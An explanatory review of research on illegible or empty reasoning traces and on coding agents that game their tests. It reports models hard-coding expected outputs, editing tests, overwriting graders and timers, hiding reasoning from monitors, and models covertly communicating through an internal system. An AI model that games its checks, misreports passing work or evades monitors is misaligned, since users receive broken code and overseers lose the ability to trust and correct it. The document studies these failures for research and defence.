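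That comparison probably flatters the new method. The older method's prover had to write its proof without any working beforehand, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low score. They ran no test with human readers, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. Their "faithfulness" score of 99.8% is the share of translations with the same final answer as the solver, so it doesn't measure whether a translation describes how the solver got there. This may not matter to someone checking a sum, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a translation could mislead someone who wants to know why the model did what it did as much as the two arguments about X and Y.

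### Fourteen models on graduate science questions

A GPT-4 model solving grade-school problems is quite different from the reasoning models that people use. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) evaluated 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

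A language model graded the traces in chunks of about 5,000 characters, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. A score of 1 means ordinary prose. At 3, the text is somewhat condensed, and above 5 it is difficult to monitor. By 7 or 8, the text jumps between unrelated words and several languages, though a relevant chemical term may still appear.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, but those models still wrote their final answers in perfectly coherent prose. The traces usually started out clear and deteriorated as they went on. Harder questions produced less legible traces, even after Jose adjusted for their greater length. Jose reports in one account that legibility is mostly unrelated to model size, but in the conference abstract that larger models trained in the same way tend to write less legible traces. There were too few models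 of each type to be confident in either finding.

Jose considers reinforcement learning the likely cause, mainly because R1 and R1-Zero often wrote illegible text and DeepSeek-V3 almost never did. The comparison is suggestive, but part of the gap could exist because V3 learned to write clearly during its training as an assistant, which R1-Zero did not have. Separating the two explanations would require a legibility score for the models' shared base, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

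The Claude models show that a capable reasoning model can write readable traces, but outsiders can't tell what Anthropic did differently. Jose notes that they gained less from reasoning at length than the other models did, so they may have had less of this kind of training. Anthropic may also have trained the traces, or the answers, in a way that kept the prose clear. Qwen3 is also hard to interpret, because its developers fine-tuned it on clean traces twice, once after a stage of reinforcement learning.

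A more serious problem is that the R1 result changed when a different company hosted the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the experiment with Jose's own code, changing only the host, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original run, 29.4% of the traces scored above 7, while in the new one none scored above 5. Both hosts apparently stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so that doesn't explain the difference. A commenter on the post also reported trouble reproducing the result. Some of the gibberish may therefore come from how the original host ran R1 rather than from R1's training. The rerun didn't include R1-Zero or QwQ, but DeepSeek had also found R1-Zero's traces hard to read, which independently supports the finding for that model.

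### Does the model need the garbled text?

Jose tested this on QwQ. He cut each trace where a chunk first scored 6 or more, gave the readable beginning to a fresh copy of the model, and made it answer immediately. Performance dropped sharply.

He has reported the size of the drop both as a 36% increase in incorrect answers and as a 53% reduction in accuracy. These figures can describe the same data in two ways. If wrong answers rose by 36 percentage points, accuracy fell from about 68% before the cut to 32% after it. If they rose by 36% of their original number, accuracy fell from about 40% to 19%. The first reading seems more natural for a model of QwQ's strength, but the illegible traces came disproportionately from hard questions, so a starting accuracy of 40% is also possible. Without the underlying counts, it's safest to say that the model lost about half its correct answers.

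However, the test removes more than gibberish. It also removes any clear reasoning that came later and prevents the model from continuing to work. Cutting a readable trace at the same point would also reduce accuracy somewhat. A more useful test would compare illegible traces with legible ones of the same length, cut at the same place. The drop shows that QwQ had not finished reasoning when its text became illegible, but not that it needed the illegible text.

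His other experiment avoids this problem by leaving the traces whole. He sampled 100 responses from QwQ for each question and checked whether legibility correlated with correctness. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, with an average of r = 0.061. With 100 samples, chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.1 in either direction, so the mixed signs mean little. The garbled text may serve some purpose, but it isn't a generally better way of thinking.

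Even a correlation this small could matter during training. If half the traces were garbled and half the answers were right, r = 0.061 would correspond to a gap of about six percentage points in accuracy between the two styles. That gap is too small to help a user decide which answers to trust, but if it steadily favoured garbled text, it could still make such text more common during training, as in the earlier worked example with a gap of ten points. Jose measured the finished model, so we can't tell from his figure how large the gap was while QwQ was in training, or which style it favoured.

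### Three explanations

Jose considers three explanations for illegible traces. The simplest is that they are an artefact of unstable reinforcement learning, which slightly damaged the model and left it producing random text that serves no purpose. If so, removing the text should not hurt the model's performance. The truncation test is evidence against this explanation, though not very strong evidence, for the reasons given above.

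Another possibility is that the models have learned to compress their reasoning, or to encode it in a form that people can't read. If so, they should do better with garbled traces than with clear ones on the same question, or at least do as well with fewer words. The near-zero correlation is fairly strong evidence against the first prediction. Jose also points to the Claude models, which performed very well with legible reasoning.

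He favours an explanation he calls vestigial reasoning, in which the strange words are leftovers. Since training reinforces whole outputs, the model may come to rely on words that happened to precede a useful step, much as a speaker might rely on "um". Removing them would then make the model perform worse, even though they carry no information and offer no advantage over plain English. This explanation fits both of Jose's results, but it would also fit many others, which makes it hard to refute.

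*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* suggests a cleaner test, in which one copy of the base model is fine-tuned on the original traces and another on the same traces with the gibberish deleted. Each copy would be trained on the kind of text it had to write, so the experiment wouldn't confuse the effect of missing information with the effect of an unfamiliar prompt. If the copies did equally well, the gibberish contained no information that the model needed.

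### Attempts to produce gibberish on purpose

The same write-up describes attempts to create illegible reasoning in two small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with GRPO on mathematics problems and varied the sampling temperature, the KL term and the reward for length. Another language model rated some of the traces for readability from 0 to 100.

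High temperature was the most effective. It makes the model produce odd text more often, and the reward can then reinforce that text. With a temperature of 1.5 and a small bonus for randomness, the output in several runs filled up with foreign characters and programming terms, while accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose. Little or none of this happened at 1.3 or without the bonus. In longer runs on a larger set of problems, the gibberish did appear without the bonus, and it persisted after the researchers lowered the temperature back to 1.

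These traces still contained every step of the calculation in plain English, mixed with nonsense. One solution to a problem about saving for a phone breaks off mid-sentence into code fragments, then resumes with the correct subtraction. This looks like drift, since the nonsense doesn't change the answer. Some of the same odd tokens also appeared in independent runs, so the nonsense isn't purely random.

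The KL experiments also tested a negative coefficient, which rewards the model for moving away from the reference model. The models earned this reward easily by solving the problem normally and then appending hundreds of repeated symbols. At a low temperature of 0.3, models trained with a coefficient of −0.05 often stayed fully legible. No developer would train a model this way, but the result shows that rewarding a model for moving away from the reference model doesn't necessarily turn its reasoning into a code.

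Length budgets did not produce compressed reasoning, although they had seemed the most likely way to get it. In a short run that mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, responses under the 10-token budget shrank only to about 270 tokens, with 86.5% accuracy compared with 88.8% under the 500-token budget. When the researchers set a budget of 50 tokens and trained for longer, the model learned to write exactly 50 tokens and largely stopped calculating. A gradually shrinking budget produced responses of about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The model wrote short, legible and often useless plans. The researchers find this somewhat reassuring because many developers use token budgets.

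A reader of the post reported a less reassuring result. He was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, and its traces kept shrinking because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. He added a penalty for traces outside a window of 800 to 1,200 tokens, and they turned into strange, meandering filler. A window centred on 600 tokens gave normal prose, while one centred on 1,600 gave complete gibberish. Higher temperatures made the traces degrade faster. He had deleted the logs, so this is an anecdote, but it is plausible because rewarding a model for writing more than the problem needs rewards padding, whether or not the padding makes sense. In the published experiments, a model with a 500-token budget made up a second problem to fill the space, which may be a milder form of the same effect.

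All these models were small, and most of the pressures were stronger than a developer would normally apply. Another commenter expects longer training to make models start using gibberish simply because it is there. The experiments don't rule this out.

### Clear traces that do no work

Outcome-only reward can also leave a trace that is short and grammatical but empty. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for each of two ways this can happen.

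Causal importance asks how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace after each token k and record p_k, the probability that the model would then give the answer it eventually gave. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the whole trace of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.95 before it starts reasoning and throughout the trace, CIR is 0 and the trace made no difference. If the probability is 0.05 for the first half of the trace and 0.95 for the second, CIR is about 0.25 using natural logarithms.

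Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader needs the question to work out the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to infer it from what is left, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. This test is lenient because a trace can leave out steps and still point to one answer, so a low average is more informative than a high one.

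Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and compared each trained version with the original. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. In another of their models, Llama-3.2-3B, the trace for one type of logic puzzle eventually consisted of a perfectly readable phrase copied from the instructions, "reasoning process here".

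One explanation is that these tasks don't require written reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained the model to answer without a trace. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, answering without a trace did better by about 5 percentage points on average. Where either measure ended high, training with a trace gave an advantage of 18 points. Training apparently preserved the model's reasoning where it raised the reward and let it deteriorate elsewhere, as we would expect from drift.

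The decline is far from universal. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also improved on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Sufficiency also generally rose in the 7-billion-parameter model. A large model trained on hard mathematics may therefore keep its traces informative without any special reward, and this case is closer to how developers use the training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trace length correlated with both causal importance (0.7) and sufficiency (0.59), so pressure to write less could reduce both.

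### Restoring the working

Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. In one, they picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn how to approach the tasks rather than the solutions. The table gives approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

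| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Two to eight examples were enough to stop the collapse in sufficiency. With the larger sets, accuracy also rose instead of falling, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The model seems to have lacked a good method for these tasks at first, and outcome-only reward could not reinforce a method the model never tried. DeepSeek's cold-start data for R1 may have helped for the same reason.

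The other repair needs no examples and instead adds the measure itself to the reward. The total is the outcome reward plus a weight times either CIR or SR. With a weight of 1, rewarding either measure improved it and usually the other as well, while final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three more runs with the CIR reward, at a weight of 0.8, gave similar accuracy. The researchers did not repeat the SR runs because of the cost of calls to GPT-4o-mini. The added rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, and they made the wording of the traces less varied.

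A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace. To account for this, Yu and colleagues rescored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and much of the improvement remained. Rewarding a trace for looking good can still make it differ from the reasoning the model actually uses.

The legibility tax was about half the gain in accuracy for Kirchner and colleagues and almost none of it for Yu and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues set a much lower standard for legibility. Their traces had to lead a fairly strong model to an answer, whereas Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs to withstand deliberate deception and showed that people under time pressure could check them. No one has tested whether people find the repaired traces of Yu and colleagues easier to check.

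### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths.

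Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a model's trace and other output what the model is doing, including whether it is misbehaving. It could fall because the prose is garbled or because a clearly written trace leaves out the part that matters. OpenAI's statement is therefore not evidence that people find Astra's traces harder to read, and it doesn't identify outcome-only reward as the cause.

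The model's design is another possible cause. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. The model can then do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until no one could follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If architecture is part of the problem, changing the reward will help only with the reasoning that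 a model still writes down.

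## Code fitted to its tests

Running a program on a handful of inputs shows only that it works on those inputs. Overfit code passes the tests used to grade it but fails the task those tests represent. So code may not be easier to check than a reasoning trace, even though people can run it without following the reasoning behind it.

Incorrect code can pass its tests in three ways. The model may make an honest attempt that contains a bug no test triggers. It may special-case the tests by writing code that checks for their inputs and returns the expected outputs. Or it may alter the tests, or the program that scores them, so that bad code passes. Only special-casing and alteration are reward hacking, because in the first case the model still attempted the task.

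The boundary between special-casing and an ordinary bug isn't always clear. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, which Taucher (2025) quotes on a forum for users of the Lean proof assistant, describes special-casing as writing insufficiently general solutions to pass tests. A bug can also make a solution insufficiently general, so the term is clearer if it covers only code that depends on the particular inputs in the tests.

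### A leap-year function

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns "true" for leap years. Leap years are divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. The grader runs three tests: 2000 should give true, 2023 false and 2024 true. The table shows four outputs that pass and how they would do on two more tests.

| Output | What the code does | Three tests | 2028 (true) | 1900 (false) |
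|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | applies the full rule | pass | pass | pass |
| Honest bug | checks only for divisibility by 4 | pass | pass | fail |
| Lookup table | returns true for 2000 and 2024, false for anything else | pass | fail | pass |
| Altered test | always returns true, and rewrites the 2023 test to accept that | pass | pass | fail |

If the model wrote eight outputs and only these four passed, GRPO would give each of the four the same advantage, +1. The update would reinforce the lookup table as strongly as the general solution.

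Adding 2028 as a hidden fourth test changes the lookup table's advantage from +1 to about −0.77, but the honest bug and the altered test still pass. Testing 1900 instead would catch those two but miss the lookup table, which returns false for every year it doesn't list. To catch the alteration directly, a grader has to restore the original test file before running it.

A model can write a lookup table only if it knows or can guess the expected outputs. Developers can hide the tests for a competition problem, but a coding agent working in a real software project can usually open, run and edit the test files. The risk is greater on hard problems, where a special-cased solution may be the only output in its group to pass, because GRPO reinforces a lone success especially strongly.

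### How the problem came to light

Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model, when working as a coding agent, occasionally returned the values a test expected instead of implementing a general solution. It also sometimes edited tests to match its code's output. This usually happened after several general solutions had failed, particularly if the tests had conflicting requirements. The model often labelled the special case in a comment, which made it easy to find.

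Anthropic attributes this behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It is well placed to judge, because its automated classifiers found the pattern in training transcripts after user testing had missed it. It also says changes to training significantly reduced the behaviour. But the card includes no rates from before or after those changes, and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't check either claim.

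METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published reward-hacking rates for an early version of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It tested the model on two collections of software and AI research tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. The RE-Bench total excludes one task on which METR found it unclear what counted as hacking.

| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | Example |
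|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | computing the answer in advance so that the script appears fast |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | replacing the evaluator with one that always gives a perfect score |
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | overwriting the grader's timer |
| RE-Bench total | 39 of 128 | |
| HCAST total | 8 of 1,087 | |

In most of these examples, the model attacks the scorer rather than writing a lookup table. In one run, o3 had to write a fast numerical routine, but its code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that.

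o3's hacking rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times its rate on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, although those tasks may also have been harder. Part of the gap could come from how METR looked for hacking. It reviewed every run by hand in the three RE-Bench task families where it had found hacking, but relied on another language model to flag suspicious HCAST runs. When METR compared its two screening methods on runs from an older Claude model, each missed cases the other caught.

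o3 could often tell that its solution was not what the user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the numerical routine adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On Optimize LLM Foundry, it planned a hack in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, 16 of 20 when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 19 of 20 when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. With so few runs, differences of this size could easily be chance.

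METR also notes that o3 earned no reward for its scores in these tests. It infers that the model learned to hack during training and that the behavior carried over to similar tasks. This inference is reasonable, but the rates alone don't establish it.

### Tests that contradict the task

Looking for reward hacking in transcripts is slow, and reviewers can disagree about what counts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids much of this work by using tasks whose tests no solution can pass while following the specification. A language model made these tasks by changing the tests of existing programming tasks. In the "one-off" version, one test has the wrong expected output. In the "conflicting" version, an added test contradicts an existing one. For the leap-year function, a one-off test might require 2023 to be a leap year, while the conflicting version would have one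 test that requires this and another that requires the opposite.

The benchmark has 103 competition problems and 349 issues from real software projects, each in both versions. The researchers told models to follow the written specification, to stop if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. They gave the models full access to the test files and let them submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. A model that passes has almost certainly ignored the instructions, so the researchers use a model's pass rate as its cheating rate.

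GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off project tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 on 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the competition problems, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

On the conflicting project tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that an instruction not to edit the tests would not prevent. They wrote special cases, redefined when two values count as equal, and recorded extra information so that the same input could produce different outputs. For example, one test required a value to equal two different strings at once, and GPT-5 passed it by creating an object that counts as equal to any string.

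Models cheated more often on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. The researchers suggest that on a harder task, a model may need more time to understand the code before it can find a shortcut. The finding is consistent with Anthropic's observation that special-casing follows repeated failure, because every attempt at an impossible task fails until the model cheats.

One objection to the benchmark is that a model might reasonably trust the tests over the specification, as working programmers sometimes do, since a written description can be out of date. Results on the conflicting competition problems give this objection some support, because stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. But stricter instructions helped much less on the project tasks, where GPT-5's rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict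 one. Misunderstanding the user's priorities therefore can't explain most of the cheating on those tasks.

These percentages measure what models do when no legitimate solution exists, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the code that passes ordinary tests is overfit.

### Passing patches that were wrong

Researchers have rechecked code that had already passed to estimate that share. SWE-bench consists of issues from 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human developers screened. A coding agent reads a description of the issue and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue.

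*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agents. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' own fix passed.

They then looked for mistakes that even the full set of tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix give different results. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue description didn't specify the behaviour that differed.

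From these results, they estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflates the agents' reported success rates by about six percentage points. The true share could be much higher, since the same calculation gives about 31% if all the undecided patches were wrong too.

*SWE-Bench+*, a 2024 study of an older agent based on GPT-4, gives somewhat higher figures than the 11% estimate. It reports that 12.5% of the agent's passing fixes on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete.

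Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the stated problem but broke something else. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates when users switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which stopped the false errors but also let through coordinates that really were imaginary.

The agents could not see the grading tests, so most of these errors are probably unintentional. They are evidence of a weak grader rather than of reward hacking. But training on the same tests would reward every one of these patches, which could teach a model that disabling an inconvenient check is a good way to fix a bug.

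### More tests, and generated ones

Running all of a project's tests is the simplest fix, but it missed 11 of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong. Developers write tests for the mistakes they expect, and a model may make different ones.

Generated tests can help find the remaining mistakes. PatchDiff starts with functions that call or contain the changed code and that the project's tests already use. It shows a language model the two patches being compared and asks for tests that pass under one and fail under the other. It then runs each test 20 times on both patches and discards those with unstable results. PatchDiff found differences for 56 of 133 patches. Two general-purpose test generators found none, though they often failed to produce any tests.

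This method needs a correct solution for comparison, which a developer may not have for a new task. It would also be too strict as a training reward. If it treated all 77 patches the researchers examined as failures, it would rightly reject the 22 wrong ones, but also the 4 correct ones and 51 that may be fine. The model would then learn to imitate arbitrary choices by the original programmers. Someone has to decide which differences matter, so the process is much less automated.

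### Hidden and read-only tests

Hiding the tests prevents a model from copying their expected outputs. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating on their impossible project tasks fell to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes came from code that seemed general enough to accommodate unexpected tests, so a pass on this benchmark isn't always cheating. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, because tests help an agent find its mistakes.

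Making the tests read-only restored that performance. It was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it doesn't prevent a model from special-casing the tests or redefining equality. A developer could combine the two by giving the model one set of tests to work with and basing the reward on another. This would catch the lookup table in the leap-year example, but an accidental bug would still pass if neither set covered it.

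Coding agents sometimes gain access to hidden tests. In a 2026 audit, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that one agent had obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they required. Another agent found a web page that exposed the hidden tests and the reference solution. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Rogero's overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more elaborate case from METR's testing, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

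Feedback can also encourage cheating even when it doesn't reveal the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the models' average success rate on the original project tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Closing loopholes in the environment

Developers can also look for and remove ways to cheat in a training environment, either before training begins or as they appear. For example, they can delete leaked solutions, restrict internet access and prevent the agent's code from changing the grader. METR recommends that when a monitor finds a hack, the developer fix the flaw in the scoring function instead of punishing the model. The fix makes the reward more accurate for every later output, even if the monitor would have missed the next hack.

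This approach is weak because somebody has to find each loophole. Rogero reports that when the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. OpenAI had a more serious failure in 2026. It discovered that its models had been exploiting an internal software system to communicate, and it patched the vulnerabilities. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and they later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks.

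Blocking access to known solutions addresses copying, which is a slightly different problem from overfitting. Rogero reports that in Cursor's audit, a model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix. A copied fix may work on every input, so it isn't overfit. But if training rewards copying, the model learns to search for answers, which won't help a user whose bug nobody has fixed before.

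### Penalties for detected special-casing

A developer can instead have a monitor read each output and subtract reward when it finds special-casing. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors on transcripts in which a model had passed an impossible task. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on competition problems, but on the project tasks Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

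Monitors missed some cheating that came with a plausible excuse. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this, even though the task was to stop using the old names.

Suppose a special-cased solution receives a reward of 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it, while an honest failure receives 0. At a detection rate of 60%, special-casing averages −0.2, which is worse than failing honestly. At 42%, it averages +0.16, which is better. Even at 60%, every special-cased solution that the monitor misses receives full reward. Training will therefore favor subtle special cases over obvious ones, and the detection rate is likely to fall.

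METR warns of this and adds that a model might learn to leave the reasoning that reveals the hack out of its trace. Rogero reports that using a reasoning-trace monitor in the training signal can lead models to disguise their reasoning while they continue to hack. The fix can therefore damage something else people want, a trace they can use to check the model.

Monitors can also penalise good code. A correct leap-year function needs an exception for century years, and real software has many such exceptions. Someone who knows the calendar can see why this one is needed, but in an unfamiliar project it may be hard to tell a necessary exception from one that exists only to pass a test.

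### Rates after repair

Some of the largest documented reductions in cheating came when Zhong and colleagues let models that got stuck flag the task for human intervention, which ended the attempt. On the conflicting project tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Flagging a task also leaves the user without working code, though a report that the tests contradict the task is more useful than a false pass.

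*Reward Hacking*, a 2026 online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used its own impossible tasks, so the rates aren't comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*.

| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
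| Using a graphical interface | neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a graphical interface | warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less often in all four conditions, and the warning had a larger effect on it. But it still hacked one in five of the impossible coding problems after a warning. The summary doesn't identify which change in training was responsible, so we can't tell from these rates which repair worked. Such figures can also be wrong when first published. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected its results for a similar test in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

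The improvement doesn't extend to every developer or every kind of task. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's June 2026 evaluation than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The model cheated so much that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of its abilities.

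## Code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain

Better tests can catch overfit code, but they only run the program, so they don't measure how maintainable its code is. Maintainability is how easily a person or an agent can understand, change and extend working code. It matters because most useful software changes many times after its first version. When a training task ends as soon as the tests have run, any trouble the code causes later doesn't affect the reward.

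### Three ways to measure it

Static metrics are numbers that a program computes from code without running it. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds roughly 1. Other metrics count duplicated lines or total length. Static metrics take little compute and give the same result every time, but they measure features that programmers associate with difficult code, so the scores don't always match how difficult the code is.

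Reviewers can judge the code instead. In an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change, or pull request. They consider naming, documentation and the project's conventions, which no general metric covers. But maintainers disagree with one another, and they also reject code for ordinary bugs.

A third method is to ask somebody to make the next change and see whether the change works. This is closest to the definition of maintainability, but it is slow, and the result depends on which change comes next and who makes it.

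Suppose an online shop needs code to calculate the postage for several countries. The table shows three versions that pass the same tests.

| Version | Complexity | Would a maintainer merge it? | Does the next change work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long function with 11 decisions, in the project's usual style | 12 | yes | yes |
| Two short functions with the same decisions, undocumented and badly named | 6 and 7 | no | yes |
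| Two short, tidy functions that charge nothing for an unknown country, where the rest of the shop expects an error | 6 and 7 | yes, unless the reviewer spots the zero | no, the new checkout page offers free postage |

With a complexity limit of 10, a static check would reject only the long function, even though adding a country to it takes just one more branch. The maintainer would reject only the undocumented version, and only the third version would break later. If no test uses an unknown country, a reward based on the tests gives all three versions the same advantage.

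### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used static metrics to track code as it grew. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and work with that choice at later checkpoints.

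In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to handle only Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The agent will have to rewrite much of its first version if it built that version around Python instead of making the language easy to swap. The agent never sees the tests, which include all those from earlier checkpoints.

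The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the code's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines, so if the long postage function has 36 lines, its mass is 12 × 6 = 72. If the shop's code also has four small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and nine lines, they have a mass of 9 each, and erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. Splitting the long function into two would reduce erosion to zero, although the program would still make the same 11 decisions.

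Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and compared the models' code with that of 473 open-source Python projects. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history. In the table, a step is one checkpoint for an agent and one sampled commit for a human project. The human growth figures are medians.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
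| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced a standard library call with a hand-written loop that repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options.

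The difference in levels is large, and only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. The difference in growth is harder to interpret because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a commit may change a few lines in a million-line project. Erosion would change less per commit than per checkpoint even if the same programmer wrote both.

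No agent passed every test for any problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Across the benchmark, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Increasingly disordered code could explain these changes, but so could harder specifications later in the problem. To separate the two, we would need to give the same agent the same late specification with better code to build on.

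### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR has twice asked whether patches that pass tests are good enough for the projects they were written for. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

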